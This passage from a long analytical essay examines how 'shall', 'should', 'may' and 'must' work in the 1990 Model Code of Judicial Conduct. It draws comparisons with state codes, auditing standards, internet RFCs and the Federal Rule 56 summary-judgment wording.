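Suppose a court reporter tells a judge that she overheard a fellow judge discussing a custody case on the phone with the father's lawyer, without the mother's lawyer. Section 3B(7) forbids most conversations of this kind. The court reporter is reliable, so a violation is likely, but the judge didn't hear the call and doesn't know what the two men discussed. The "should" in Section 3D therefore applies to her. The commentary mentions speaking to the colleague directly and reporting him as possible responses. If she asks him and he explains that he was only moving a hearing date, the matter may well end there, because the code allows private calls about scheduling when neither side gains from them and the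 judge on the call promptly tells the other side. If she does nothing, she has ignored good advice, but no commission can discipline her under Section 3D.

Now suppose that the judge is checking the court's accounts and finds that a colleague has claimed expenses for conferences he never attended. When she asks him, he admits it. She now has actual knowledge, and false claims for public money surely raise a substantial question about his fitness, so she has to inform the body that starts disciplinary proceedings. His private promise to repay the money isn't enough, however sincere, and if she keeps quiet she breaks a binding rule herself.

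The two duties differ in precision as well as force. "Inform the appropriate authority" specifies an act and, read with the glossary, a recipient, while "take appropriate action" leaves the judge to decide what is appropriate. In Maine, *Me. Code. Jud. Cond. 2.15* connects the importance of the choice between "shall" and "should" with the subjective judgments judges have to make, "often on less than complete information". It also quotes an advisory committee's 1993 notes, which add referral to a substance abuse treatment agency to the ABA's list of options. Referral may do more good than a formal complaint if the problem is alcohol.

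The line between the two duties gives a judge some reason to avoid finding out about misconduct, though. If a lawyer she trusts tells her that a colleague has taken a bribe, the code merely advises her to act, because she has only information, even though bribery is among the most serious kinds of judicial misconduct. If she asked more questions and gained knowledge, she would be required to act. The code allows a commission to infer knowledge from circumstances, which will catch the most blatant cases of deliberate ignorance. However, Section 3D imposes no duty to inquire, whereas Section 3E requires a judge to keep informed about her finances.

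The colleague can't sue the judge for speaking up, because Section 3D(3) gives judges an absolute privilege for whatever Section 3D requires or permits.

The new Section 3D is firmer than the 1972 rule about known, serious misconduct and softer about everything else. The softening is easy to miss because the verb stayed the same. Under both codes, a judge who hears a credible report of a minor violation "should" act, but only the 1972 code made this a duty.

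Florida's court instead replaced "should" with "shall", as commenters had asked. Under the adopted Sections 3D(1) and 3D(2), a judge who "receives information or has actual knowledge" that a violation is substantially likely "shall take appropriate action". Among states that later adopted versions of the ABA's 2007 rule, Arkansas uses "shall" for both duties, as the ABA's text does (*Ark. Code. Jud. Cond. 2.15*), while Washington uses "should" for both (*Wash. Code. Jud. Cond. 2.15*).

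| Code | Another judge has probably broken the code | She knows of a violation that puts his fitness in question |
|---|---|---|
| ABA, 1990 | should take appropriate action | shall inform the authority |
| Florida, 1994 | shall take appropriate action | shall take appropriate action |
| Arkansas | shall take appropriate action | shall inform the authority |
| Washington | should take appropriate action | should inform the authority |

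In Florida, the judge who heard about the phone call now has to act, although a conversation with her colleague is probably enough. But Florida has no separate duty to inform the authority, so the judge who discovered the false expenses also has to take "appropriate action", and the commentary still lists direct communication with the offender as one form of it. She could argue that a stern talk and repayment of the claim were appropriate. A commission might well disagree, but it would have to show that only a report would be appropriate, which it wouldn't have to show under the ABA's wording. Florida therefore strengthened the rule for likely misconduct but replaced a precise duty with a vague one for the worst cases. Overton doesn't explain the missing duty. The omission may have been an oversight, because the code still defines "appropriate authority", a phrase that Section 3D now uses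 only in its commentary.

Arkansas seems to have the best of these rules. Its judges have a binding duty in both situations, and in the more serious one they know exactly what it is. The effect of Washington's rule depends heavily on what "should" means there. A judge who conceals a colleague's bribe-taking can be disciplined for breaching the reporting rule if "should" means what it meant in the 1972 code, but not if it has the 1990 definition.

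### A duty with room for good reasons

In a rule like Section 3D(1), "should" arguably ought to mean "act, unless you have a good reason not to", which lawyers call a presumptive duty. None of these readings gives the word that meaning, though some drafters outside the judiciary have defined it that way.

In 2004 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, defined the verbs in its standards in *Rule 3101, Certain Terms Used in Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards*. "Must", "shall" and "is required" mark an unconditional responsibility, which the auditor has to fulfil "in all cases in which the circumstances exist to which the requirement applies". "Should" marks a "presumptively mandatory" responsibility, which she has to fulfil unless she can demonstrate that what she did instead was "sufficient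 to achieve the objectives of the standard". Weaker terms such as "may" and "could" require her to consider the suggested step and then use her professional judgment.

Suppose that under an auditing standard, an auditor should write to a company's largest customers to confirm what they owe. One customer never answers letters, so the auditor checks bank records instead and finds that the customer paid the whole debt three weeks after the end of the financial year. She has departed from a "should", but the payment is good evidence that the debt was real, which is what the letter was meant to establish. If she had skipped the letters because she was behind schedule, she would have violated the standard. In either case, she has to justify the departure and record her reasons in the audit file.

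In *Statement Regarding Imperatives in Board Standards*, board member Goelzer (2004) thought that the rule mostly wrote down how sophisticated accountants already interpreted the standards. He saw the duty to document departures as its one real addition, and the GAO, Congress's audit agency, especially supported that part of the proposal. The SEC, the federal agency that oversees the PCAOB, recorded one commenter's fear that standard setters would overuse "must" and that mandatory procedures, applied where they didn't fit, might "provoke unthinking performance". The board expected to use unconditional duties sparingly. A reliable middle category makes that easier, because drafters can use it for steps they want taken in nearly every case instead of choosing between an inflexible rule and a suggestion.

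Internet engineers had a similar definition earlier. Scott Bradner's RFC 2119, *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (1997), defines the verbs used in RFCs (Requests for Comments), the numbered documents that contain the technical standards for exchanging data between computers. "MUST" is "an absolute requirement of the specification" and "MAY" means that an item is "truly optional". "SHOULD" means that "there may exist valid reasons in particular circumstances to ignore a particular item", though anyone who does so must first understand and weigh the consequences.

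RFC 5321, the standard for sending email, uses both "must" and "should" in its rule on retries. A server that fails to deliver a message must, without exception, wait before trying again, because immediate retries could overload a machine that was already having trouble. The wait should be at least 30 minutes, but an engineer whose software can tell why the delivery failed may have good grounds for a different interval.

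Bradner wrote in RFC 2119 that the key words were "often capitalized", and readers disagreed about whether a lower-case "should" also carried the special meaning. Barry Leiba settled this in RFC 8174 (2017), which applies the definitions to the key words "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals". An author can now write "this should take a few seconds" without creating a requirement. The 1990 Model Code has the same ambiguity and does not resolve it, since its asterisks mark terms like "knows" but not "shall", "should" or "may".

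RFC 2119 and auditing standards differ over who judges the reasons for departing from a "should". An engineer who ignores a "SHOULD" has to weigh the consequences, but RFC 2119 doesn't require her to record her reasons or convince anyone else. If she judges badly, her software may work poorly with other people's. An auditor has to persuade a regulator who can read her file, so her "should" is much closer to a duty.

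Section 3D(1) would change considerably if its "should" had the auditors' meaning. The judge who heard about the phone call would have to act or be able to justify not acting. "He had already reported himself" would be a good justification, but "we have lunch together" would not. Georgia's definition would also improve, because a judge would know that discipline depends on whether she had an adequate reason. A presumptive duty differs from leniency, as *Alvino* shows. New Jersey's court declined to decide whether the judge's reasons for the two delays were good enough and excused him on his record as a whole. Under such a duty, his reasons would have been the main issue.

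The auditors' system depends on conditions that courts lack. Auditors already keep a file on every engagement, and PCAOB inspectors read a sample of these files, so they might notice a missing explanation. A judge who decides not to report a colleague makes no record, and she might be reluctant to make one, since a memo explaining her silence would name the colleague and could come up in later proceedings. Without some record, a commission would hear her reasons only after a complaint, when she would have had time to think of better ones.

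## "Shall" and the difference between a binding duty and a precise one

A judge who reads "shall" in the 1990 Model Code knows that the rule binds her, but she may still have little idea what it requires in a particular situation. The verb determines only the rule's force, while how precise the rule is depends on the rest of the sentence.

### Three rules with the same verb

A judge can tell in advance what "A judge shall not practice law" (Section 4G) forbids. She can't take clients or appear in court for a neighbour. The American Bar Association's code exempts unpaid legal help for relatives, though according to the commentary she may not act as a relative's advocate or negotiator. So she can suggest changes to her son's lease, but she can't negotiate it with the landlord.

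Even this rule is imprecise in places. The drafters didn't define practising law, and their definition of family includes any relative with whom the judge has "a close familial relationship". That presumably covers a cousin she is close to and excludes one she rarely sees. But a judge who is unsure can easily avoid breaking the rule by telling the cousin to hire a lawyer.

Under Section 3B(4), a judge "shall be patient, dignified and courteous" to the people in her courtroom. She knows that screaming at a witness would break this rule. But suppose a lawyer asks the same question for the sixth time and she says, "We've all heard the answer, counsel. Sit down." Reasonable commissioners could disagree about whether that breaks it. Avoiding borderline conduct is also harder here, because she "shall require" order in court and "shall dispose of" cases promptly, and a judge who never interrupts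 anyone will do neither. The drafters saw this tension and wrote in the commentary that judges can be "efficient and businesslike" while remaining patient. That is true, but it doesn't help her decide what to say to the lawyer.

Canon 2 is even vaguer. A judge "shall avoid impropriety and the appearance of impropriety" in everything she does. Whether her conduct appears improper depends on what "reasonable minds" would make of it, so she has to predict other people's reactions as well as control her own behaviour. The commentary settles a few cases. She can't use court letterhead for private business, or mention her job to try to get out of a traffic ticket. She also can't arrange a meeting at a club that she knows practises invidious discrimination, although Section 2C bars only membership of such clubs.

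Most of a judge's life falls outside those examples. Suppose she has played tennis every Saturday for twenty years with a lawyer whose firm often appears in her court, though he currently has no case before her. If she stops playing to be safe, the same reasoning would lead her to give up many of her other friends. Yet according to the commentary to Canon 4, a judge should not become isolated from her community.

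The drafters chose this vagueness. They explained that the prohibition had to be general because it was "not practicable to list all prohibited acts". An exhaustive list would also have excused any judge who disgraced the office in a way the drafters had not foreseen. The general wording gives judges less warning of what is prohibited but covers more misconduct, and the drafters would have faced the same choice with any verb.

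A rule can also be precise but have little binding force, as Washington's rule on reporting a colleague's serious misconduct does if "should" has its 1990 meaning there.

### Rules of reason

The preamble qualifies "shall" at two stages. The first is deciding whether a judge has broken a rule at all. The canons and sections are "rules of reason", so a commission has to read them in the light of all the relevant circumstances and consistently with the constitution, statutes, other court rules and case law. Section 3B(8), for example, requires judges to decide cases promptly. If a judge took eight months over a ruling but spent five of them in hospital, a commission could find that she had been as prompt as the circumstances allowed and so had not broken the rule.

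The second qualification applies once a commission has found a breach. Whether it then imposes discipline, and how much, depends on factors such as the seriousness of the breach, any pattern of improper activity, and the effect on other people or the courts. The list is not exhaustive, and Maine's *Code of Judicial Conduct* adds any history of previous violations. The ABA's text introduces the first three factors with "should". The California Judges Association's *California Code of Judicial Ethics* lists the same three without "should". Under it, the decision "requires" a reasoned application of the code and consideration of factors like these.

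Maine's notes describe two cases that show how much a pattern of discourtesy can matter. In *Matter of Kellam* (1986), the state's highest court found more than 40 incidents in which a judge had been discourteous to members of the public. It treated them together as a serious violation, censured and suspended him, and made him forfeit salary. In *Matter of Hart* (1990), a lawyer complained of discourteous treatment in the judge's chambers. The court imposed no discipline because the incident was isolated, the judge hadn't raised his voice or used undignified language, and he was dealing with what he took to be the lawyer's own misconduct. The court wrote that discipline was for misconduct more serious than "the mistakes and frailties of the ordinary judge". Maine's code at the time used "should" throughout, and the court treated it as mandatory, so the verb can't explain the different outcomes.

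The seriousness of a violation can justify discipline, as a pattern did in *Kellam*. In *Matter of Benoit* (1987), a trial judge had published letters criticising an appellate court before the cases concerned were finally decided. The court found it "difficult to conceive of a more egregious violation" of the canon, which exists partly to keep the public from thinking the courts unfair. It censured and suspended him, took part of his salary and sent him on an ethics course.

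A judge can therefore be fairly confident that one sharp remark won't end her career and that forty will put it at risk, but she can't tell where between one and forty the risk begins. A precise rule leaves her less to guess. If she drafts a contract for a friend, she knows that she has practised law and is unsure only what the commission will do about it. If she was short with a lawyer, she has to guess both whether she broke the rule and what the consequences will be.

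### "Must" in the commentary

The 1990 drafters did not intend the commentary to add any rules, yet they used the undefined word "must" in it more than thirty times. In ordinary English "must" is at least as strong as "shall", so a judge who finds it in the commentary has good reason to be puzzled.

Many of these sentences only repeat a rule. "A judge must not testify voluntarily as a character witness" comes directly after a section under which a judge "shall not" do so. Others apply a rule to a case that the rule doesn't mention. Under Section 4C(3)(b), a judge "shall not personally participate" in raising funds for a charity. According to the commentary, she must not be a speaker or guest of honour at a fund-raising event, though she may attend. Without this sentence, she might reasonably think that an after-dinner speech about the charity's work was not fund-raising. Much of the code's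 precision comes from commentary like this, which clarifies what the section's binding duty covers.

In a few places the drafters seem to have put duties in the commentary that the rules do not contain. Sometimes a judge who ought to step aside has to hear an urgent matter because no other judge is available. The commentary to Section 3E says that she "must disclose on the record" the reason she might have been disqualified, but the section itself does not require this. Similarly, the ban on investigating the facts of a case appears only in the commentary to Section 3B(7).

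The Scope section of the ABA's 2007 code explains what "must" means in a comment. The comment itself is not binding, and the word means that the rule, "properly understood, is obligatory as to the conduct at issue". Comments neither add to nor subtract from the duties in the rules. The Wyoming Commission on Judicial Conduct and Ethics publishes the section, which also appears in Montana's *Code of Judicial Conduct*.

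Under this explanation, the charity dinner is an easy case, because speaking at a fund-raiser is a way of participating in fund-raising, which the 1990 text already forbids. Investigating facts is harder. Suppose a judge drives out to look at the junction where an accident happened. Nobody has communicated with her, so the ban on private communications doesn't obviously apply. But the same section gives the parties a right to be heard, and they can't answer evidence they don't know she has. A commission could make a respectable case on that basis, and would have to, because it couldn't discipline her under the comment alone. The duty to disclose in an emergency is harder still, since Section 3E is about stepping aside and a judge who acts in an emergency stays on the case.

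The 2007 explanation is an improvement because a commission can use it to find where the duty is stated. It doesn't help much when people disagree about what the rule means "properly understood", which is when a judge is most likely to consult the comment.

### The case against "shall"

Some legal drafting specialists blame the word "shall" itself. Joseph Kimble's *The Many Misuses of Shall* (1992) calls it the most misused word in the legal vocabulary. They object that lawyers use it for many things besides duties. "The tenant shall pay rent monthly" imposes a duty. "A will shall bear two signatures" states a condition, because leaving a will unsigned makes it invalid but breaks no law. "The lease shall begin on 1 July" is about the future, and "members shall be free to bring guests" gives permission. Readers have to work out each time which meaning the drafter intended.

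Lewenstein (2022) reports that state and federal judges have read "shall" as "must", "may", "will", "should", "is entitled to" and "is". He also cites Kimble's figure, taken from a standard legal index, of more than 1,775 appellate decisions interpreting the word.

Bryan Garner, a writer on legal usage, called "shall" promiscuous, because lawyers use it in so many senses, and slippery, because its sense can change within a single rule without the drafter noticing. Gensler's *Must, Should, Shall* (2010) explains that Garner saw two remedies. Drafters could use "shall" only to mean "has a duty to", or they could stop using it. He thought lawyers' habits were too old for the first remedy to work, so he recommended the second. According to Mondaq's *Shall We Strive for More Clarity and Remove Shall From Our Contracts*, drafters call the first remedy the American rule and the second the ABC rule,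 after the Australian, British and Canadian drafters who first promoted it.

The federal courts' rule-makers hired Garner as a style consultant in the early 1990s and largely took his advice. In 2002 they began rewriting the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to make them clearer without changing their meaning, under style guidelines that required replacing "shall" with "must", "may" or whatever other word fitted. The old rules contained almost 500 uses of "shall", and 375 became "must". The committee changed the other 125 or so to "will", "may", "should" or the plain present tense, or cut them when tightening a sentence. This is good evidence for the critics, because up to a quarter of the "shalls" that experienced lawyers had written were not simple commands.

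### Civil Rule 56

The "shall" in Rule 56 caused more trouble than the rest. The rule covers summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. From 1938 it provided that judgment "shall be rendered" when the party asking for it had shown this and was entitled to win on the law. Lawyers disagreed about whether a judge who suspected that a trial would reveal more could still hold one.

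The committee had to pick a replacement without taking sides. It thought "must" too rigid, because the Supreme Court had written in 1986 that a trial court could deny summary judgment where a full trial seemed better. It thought "may" too weak, because in another 1986 case the Court had described summary judgment as an integral part of the federal system. So it chose "should" and added a note that judges would seldom use their discretion to deny summary judgment. When the committee published the draft in 2005, only one person, the law professor Bradley Scott Shannon, commented on the change. The new wording took effect in December 2007. Shannon's *Should Summary Judgment Be Granted?* (2008) argues that the old "shall" could not plausibly have meant "should".

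In 2008 the committee proposed other changes to Rule 56 and asked whether "should" was the right word. This time Gensler, who sat on the committee, counted 48 written comments and 25 witnesses on the point. Lawyers who usually act for defendants wanted "must", and those who usually act for plaintiffs mostly defended "should". In *Proposed amendments to Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a submission to the committee, the federal appellate judge Easterbrook (2008) favoured "must" because granting the motion whenever the facts are undisputed keeps litigation cheap. *Revising Civil Rule 56* (Cooper, 2014) sets out the case for discretion. A close motion can take longer to decide than the trial it is meant to avoid, and a judge working only from paper can't be sure what the witnesses would have added.

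The committee took neither word and restored "shall", with effect from December 2010. It explained that courts had given the phrase a meaning over seventy years and that any substitute risked changing the standard for summary judgment. It told its parent committee that "shall" had become "too sacred to be sacrificed". Some courts had recognised a discretion to refuse summary judgment and others seemed to deny it, so the committee could keep the law unchanged only by leaving that disagreement unresolved. Cooper, the committee's reporter, openly says that the "unrestrained ambiguity" of "shall" lets the courts go on working out the answer case by case.

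Critics disliked the return of "shall". Kimble, by then the rule-makers' style consultant, called it "an incredible postscript". Garner paraphrases the committee's position as "Let the courts figure it out", though he misremembers the rejected word as "may" when it was "should". His paraphrase is unkind but close to accurate. Still, once the committee had decided not to change the substance of the rule, it is hard to see what else it could have done, because any clear verb would have settled the dispute in one side's favour.

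In CounselStack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the paragraph that now says the court "shall" grant the motion also says that it "should" state its reasons. Without definitions, a reader can see that "shall" is probably stronger than "should", but not whether "shall" allows exceptions.

### Whether a definition answers the critics

Kimble did not always insist on abandoning "shall". In *The Many Misuses of Shall* he accepted that in some documents it might be best to define "shall", "must" and "may", to make clear the degree of duty and the possible consequences of a breach. Michele Asprey's *Shall Must Go* (1992) criticised him for not abandoning the word entirely. Kimble's *Rebuttal* (1992) replied that legislators define ordinary words such as "roadway" all the time, that a drafter may want different words for different degrees of duty, and that using them consistently matters most.

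The 1990 preamble comes close to what he described. The drafters tied "shall" to discipline and separated it from "should", so a judge can't argue that a "shall" only urges her to act. They also answered the question that the Rule 56 committee avoided, which was whether the person bound by "shall" could decline to do the thing. Under the judicial code, the commission can read a rule reasonably or let a minor breach go, but the judge has no general licence to depart from a rule because she thinks it best.

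The drafters were less successful at using "shall" consistently. Garner's test is to replace "shall" with "has a duty to", and it works for nearly every rule that begins "A judge shall". It fails in Section 3D(3), where a judge's reports of misconduct "shall be absolutely privileged". That sentence protects the judge from lawsuits and gives nobody a duty that a commission could enforce. When the parties agree that a disqualified judge may stay on a case, their agreement "shall be incorporated in the record" (Section 3F), but the drafters didn't specify who has to do it. In the 2003 edition, a candidate's campaign committee "shall file" a report of contributions, which "must be filed" by a deadline. This "must" is in the binding text but, unlike "shall", is not defined. These inconsistencies have probably misled no one, but they are the habits that Garner thought drafters couldn't break, and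 they appear even in a document that defines "shall".

Some evidence also suggests that definitions don't restrain courts. Lewenstein points out that Minnesota and most other places define or recognise "shall" as mandatory in their statutes, and judges still read it in half a dozen ways. But a statute book has thousands of authors, and a judge who followed the definition everywhere would reach absurd results. Courts have much less reason to stray from the definition in a judicial code, because it is short, one committee writes it, and the subject of most of its sentences is "a judge".

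The drafters could have avoided most of the difficulty by writing "must", which already means a duty in ordinary English and which few lawyers use for the future tense. They would still have needed to explain that a breach need not lead to discipline, and to define "should", the verb judges had been arguing about.

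## "May" as permission, discretion and silence

The 1990 preamble gives "shall" and "should" one definition each and "may" two. "May" can mean that a judge has discretion, or only that no specific rule covers what she wants to do. Judges must work out from the context which meaning applies.

Sometimes "may" clearly grants discretion. Under Section 3B(7)(b) of the American Bar Association's text, a judge "may obtain the advice of a disinterested expert" on the law in a pending case, provided she tells the parties whom she consulted and what the expert advised, and lets them respond. The section otherwise bans most private communications about a case, so the drafters must have considered this one and decided to leave it to her. The "may" in Section 4B is harder to interpret. A judge "may speak, write, lecture, teach" on legal and other subjects, but no section forbids lecturing. The sentence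 could be a grant of discretion or just a statement that nothing prohibits these activities.

### Express permission and silence

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew a similar distinction in Gifford Archives' *The Analysis of Norms*. He called an act weakly permitted if the authority hasn't forbidden it. An act is strongly permitted if the authority also has a norm that covers it, usually because the authority considered the act and decided to allow it. In the notation used earlier, weak permission to do *A* is the absence of O(not-*A*), while a strong permission is a norm in its own right, which von Wright wrote as P. Logicians still use the distinction. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) works out how both kinds behave across a family of formal systems.

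Von Wright separated them because nobody can list every possible act. People keep inventing new ones, and an authority that has never thought about an act hasn't decided anything by staying silent. The 1990 drafters, for instance, could have had no view on judges using social media. In California, the commentary that the state supreme court's advisory committee publishes with the California Code of Judicial Ethics now applies the same canons online as in person. The Source's *Judicial Outreach* (2026), a guide for the state's judges, says a judge can properly post about the law on social media if she takes certain precautions.

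In *Directives and Norms*, the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross (1968) doubted that permissions were a separate kind of norm and disputed von Wright's claim that permission can't be defined as the negation of obligation. In a passage that Atienza and Ruiz Manero quote, he remarked that he had never heard of a law passed to declare a new activity, such as listening to the radio, permitted. A legislature that sees no reason to interfere says nothing. Ross thought that every permissive rule in law was an exception to a prohibition.

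Many of the Model Code's permissions fit his description. Permission to take an expert's advice is an exception to the rule on private communications, and permission to manage a family firm is an exception to the rule against managing a business. Section 4B fits less well, because there is no specific ban on lecturing. I think most judges would agree that it is still worth having as reassurance. A commission would struggle to argue that teaching a class is improper in itself when the drafters expressly allowed it.

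A code's silence about an action gives a judge much less assurance that the action is allowed than express permission does. Von Wright called a system of norms closed if it includes a rule permitting everything it doesn't forbid. The Model Code has no such rule, and its ban on impropriety applies even to conduct that no section mentions. So when "may" means only that no *specific* rule covers an action, the general rules still apply to it.

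An express permission can also give fairly little protection. Von Wright distinguished toleration, where the authority undertakes only to leave a person alone, from a right, where it also forbids others to hinder the person, and from a claim, where it orders someone to enable the person to act. A judge who lectures under Section 4B has only toleration, so her chief judge breaks no rule in that section if he refuses her an afternoon off to do it. A judge who reports a colleague has something closer to a right, because Section 3D(3) also bars lawsuits against her for doing so.

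The American law professor Wesley Hohfeld had earlier used "privilege" to mean a bare freedom from duty, the kind Section 4B gives. *Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (2024) uses Hohfeld's framework to answer von Wright's worry that a bare permission is not a full one once other people are involved.

### "Subject to the requirements of this Code"

The permission in Section 4B ends with "subject to the requirements of this Code", and similar phrases appear in the rules on boards, investments and family businesses. According to the commentary, the phrase is meant to remind judges that a rule allowing something doesn't free them from the code's other rules on the same conduct.

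The reminder rules out the argument that an express permission to teach overrides the vague duty to avoid impropriety. That argument would otherwise be natural, because lawyers often read a specific provision as overriding a general one. The permission still has an effect. A judge may help to run her family's hardware shop, although Section 4D(3) otherwise keeps her out of business management. But other rules can still stop her if the shop regularly sues customers in her court or takes up much of her working week.

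Some permissions lack the phrase, including the one that lets a judge thank jurors for their service. Its absence probably changes nothing, because the commentary treats the phrase as a reminder. For example, a judge who thanked a jury in racially biased terms would still break Section 3B(5).

Judges who speak in public are still bound by the code's other requirements. Gray (1998), in *When Judges Speak Up*, a set of study materials for judges, notes that Canon 4B expressly allows them to speak and write about the law, yet commissions have disciplined judges for what they said. New Jersey's *In re Broadbelt* (1996) barred a judge from appearing regularly on Court TV to comment on cases pending in other jurisdictions. The same year, a Florida ethics committee advised a judge not to explain other courts' high-profile trials on television news. It objected partly because he would be commenting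 on pending cases, but it also worried that he would hint at his own future rulings, lend the prestige of his office to a commercial station, and build a business relationship with companies that often go to court.

Whether a judge may do a broadcast show about the law can depend on its format. A New York committee let a judge host a regular television show about the law. A South Carolina committee advised against a call-in radio show, on which the judge would have to answer strangers on the spot, with only part of the facts and no time for research.

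A judge who is unsure whether conduct is permitted can often ask an advisory committee before acting. More than 35 states had such committees by 1998. In some states the committee's answer binds the disciplinary body, and in others following it counts as evidence of good faith. In doubtful cases, this protects a judge considerably better than the word "may" does.

### A seat on a board

Section 4C(3) combines a permission with limits on it. A judge "may serve as an officer, director, trustee or non-legal advisor" of a non-profit educational, religious, charitable, fraternal or civic organisation. Suppose a fraternal society founded by Norwegian immigrants, which now runs a retirement home and a scholarship fund, invites a county judge to join its board.

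She should first check that the section covers the post, which it does because the society is private and non-profit. A government body would be different, because Section 4C(2) bars most government positions unconnected with the law. According to the commentary, a judge can't sit on a public school's board but can generally sit on a private school's. She also has to leave legal questions to the society's lawyer, because a judge can't practise law for a charity she directs.

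If the society practises invidious discrimination, Section 2C forbids her even to be a member, so the permission to serve on boards doesn't help her. Suppose it admits only people of Norwegian descent. The commentary makes allowance for groups dedicated to preserving ethnic or cultural values of legitimate common interest to their members, so a society that teaches the language and keeps up the festivals is probably acceptable. A golf club that uses ancestry to keep other people out probably isn't. The answer depends on how the society chooses its members, so she can't settle it by reading the membership list. Even if the society passes this test, her membership would still breach Canon 2 if local law prohibits its admission policy.

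She also shall not serve if the society is likely to be in proceedings that would ordinarily come before her, or to be frequently in contested cases in her own court or any court whose decisions her court reviews. If the retirement home regularly sues former residents in her court for unpaid fees, she has to refuse the seat, even if another judge hears all the debt cases. If the home goes to court once in ten years, over matters she doesn't handle, she can accept.

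The same words restrict a state supreme court justice more, because she would have to consider the home's lawsuits in every trial court whose cases her court reviews. The 1972 rule was broader still for trial judges, since it counted regular litigation "in any court". The answer can also change after a judge joins, and according to the commentary she has to re-examine her position regularly. The drafters gave the example of charitable hospitals, which had begun to appear in court more often.

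If she accepts, the fund-raising rules apply. She can help plan a campaign and manage the society's investments. The 1972 code, by contrast, discouraged judges from giving such organisations investment advice. She can't personally ask people for money, except judges over whom she has no supervisory or appellate authority. Her name can appear on the society's fund-raising letterhead, but her judicial title can appear only if the letterhead gives comparable titles for other people.

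Finally, Section 4A requires that none of a judge's outside activities cast reasonable doubt on her impartiality, demean her office or interfere with her work. This can rule out a post that passes every other test. According to The Source, a California judge may sit on a board that advises county officials about alcohol abuse, but she shouldn't advise a treatment programme to which her court refers defendants, even though that programme might never be a party to a lawsuit.

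In this example, the judge can probably accept, provided the home rarely goes to court. She is free to decline for any reason or none.

### The waiver rule

Suppose she joins, and three years later a resident injured in a fall sues the home. The case is assigned to her. She is a director of a party, so under Section 3E she has to recuse herself.

Under Section 3F, a disqualified judge "may disclose on the record" why she is disqualified and "may ask the parties and their lawyers to consider", outside her presence, whether to waive the disqualification. If they all agree without her taking part, and she is willing, she "may participate" in the case, and the agreement goes into the record. The commentary bars her from discussing a waiver with them unless the lawyers jointly propose one, because a litigant who has to tell a judge directly that he would prefer someone else isn't really free to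 refuse.

The first two uses of "may" give the judge discretion, since she can step aside and say nothing about a waiver. The third lifts a binding duty, but only if every condition is met. If the injured resident's lawyer refuses, or agrees only after the judge has urged him to, the original "shall" still applies.

In Hohfeld's terms, the parties hold a power, the ability to change someone else's legal position. They can release the judge from her duty, but she can't release herself. Similarly, users can change some of an AI model's defaults that the model can't set aside on its own.

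The parties can't waive disqualification for a judge's personal bias about a party. Section 3E disqualifies a judge for bias about a party or a party's lawyer, but Section 3F rules out waiver only for bias about a party. Read literally, the code lets a judge who is biased against a lawyer stay on the case if everyone agrees, including that lawyer.

### "May not"

The preamble defines "shall not" and "should not" but not "may not", the most ambiguous of the three. "A judge may not attend" has two readings as a rule. If "not" goes with "may", she has no permission to attend, and the sentence is a prohibition, O(not-*A*). If "not" goes with "attend", she has permission to stay away, P(not-*A*), but could also go. Von Wright's example of the second kind, in the Gifford Archives text, is "The door may be left open", which permits leaving the door alone but doesn't require it. "May not" can also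 express a guess about the facts, as in "the judge may not attend, because she has a cold".

Most readers will take "may not" in a rule as a prohibition, and Gray uses the phrase that way when she reports an opinion that a West Virginia judge "may not continue to serve" as a television station's legal correspondent. But a judge could argue that a state rule written with "may not" isn't binding, because the preamble ties discipline only to "shall" and "shall not". The judge could also cite the 2007 grouping of "may" with "should" as permissive terms, though I doubt that either argument would succeed.

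The drafters avoided the problem in Section 4C by writing every prohibition with "shall not". "Need not" or "is not required to" clearly expresses the other meaning, that there is no duty to act.

### Did the 1990 text discourage work to improve the law?

Bagula and Coates complained that the merged canon on outside activities put law reform on a par with joining a country club. Their argument depends on the canon's terms and structure as well as its verb. The 1972 code called law reform work "quasi-judicial", meaning connected with the judge's office, and kept it apart from "extra-judicial" activities such as sport or charity. The 1990 drafters dropped the term and opened the new canon with limits on everything a judge does outside court. Bagula and Coates argued that judges tend to be cautious anyway and needed to be told that such work was welcome.

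Others had objected before the ABA voted. The judges of New York City's Civil Court wanted the term "quasi-judicial" restored. Judge Harriet Henry, who represented a conference of special court judges, feared that a narrow reading of Section 4B would prohibit work to improve juvenile justice. Even Shaman, a liaison to the drafting subcommittee, later said that the code should have recognised the difference more precisely.

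Milord, the drafters' reporter, explained that everything a judge does outside her judicial duties is extra-judicial by definition, and that one set of principles ought to govern all of it. This doesn't answer the complaint, because the drafters can encourage only one of two activities that face the same limits.

The 1972 code was less encouraging than its critics remembered. The heading of the old Canon 4 used "may", and the permission was already subject to the proper performance of judicial duties and to the judge's impartiality. The sentence in which judges are "encouraged" to improve the law was also in the 1972 commentary, in almost the same words and with the same mention of juvenile justice. The ABA later removed the separate canon and the term "quasi-judicial".

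The new rules also continue to favour legal work. A judge can appear at a public hearing on matters concerning the law, but not on most other subjects. She can accept a government post only if it concerns the improvement of the law, and she can recommend projects to grant-making bodies only in that field. The rules therefore give law reform a higher standing than country clubs, although the heading does not make that distinction.

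Bagula and Coates had a stronger case on political groups. The 1972 code let judges serve on the boards of civic and charitable bodies that did not exist for their members' "economic or political advantage". The 1990 text requires only that these bodies not be "conducted for profit", and many lobbying groups are not. The ABA's House of Delegates rejected an amendment that would have restored the old phrase. A judge who wanted to lead such a group would still have to satisfy Section 4A, and a commission could reasonably find that running a campaign on sentencing law casts doubt on her impartiality in criminal cases. But she would have to infer that from a general rule, whereas the 1972 code stated the limit explicitly.

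Neither side offered figures on whether judges did less to improve the law after 1990. Bagula and Coates proposed a new heading under which judges "are encouraged to engage in quasi-judicial activities". The heading would have made the drafters' wishes plainer, though the preamble doesn't define "encouraged".

California kept "quasi-judicial" in the heading of its Canon 4, but its rule, as *Cal. R. Ct. Canon 4* reproduces it, covers "legal and nonlegal subject matters" in a single permission. The ABA's commentary encourages judges to improve the law, while California's now has only "a judge may do so". The stronger encouragement is outside the conduct code, in a separate set of administrative standards under which community outreach "should be considered an official judicial function". This is close to what Bagula and Coates wanted.

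## Whether wording matters without enforcement

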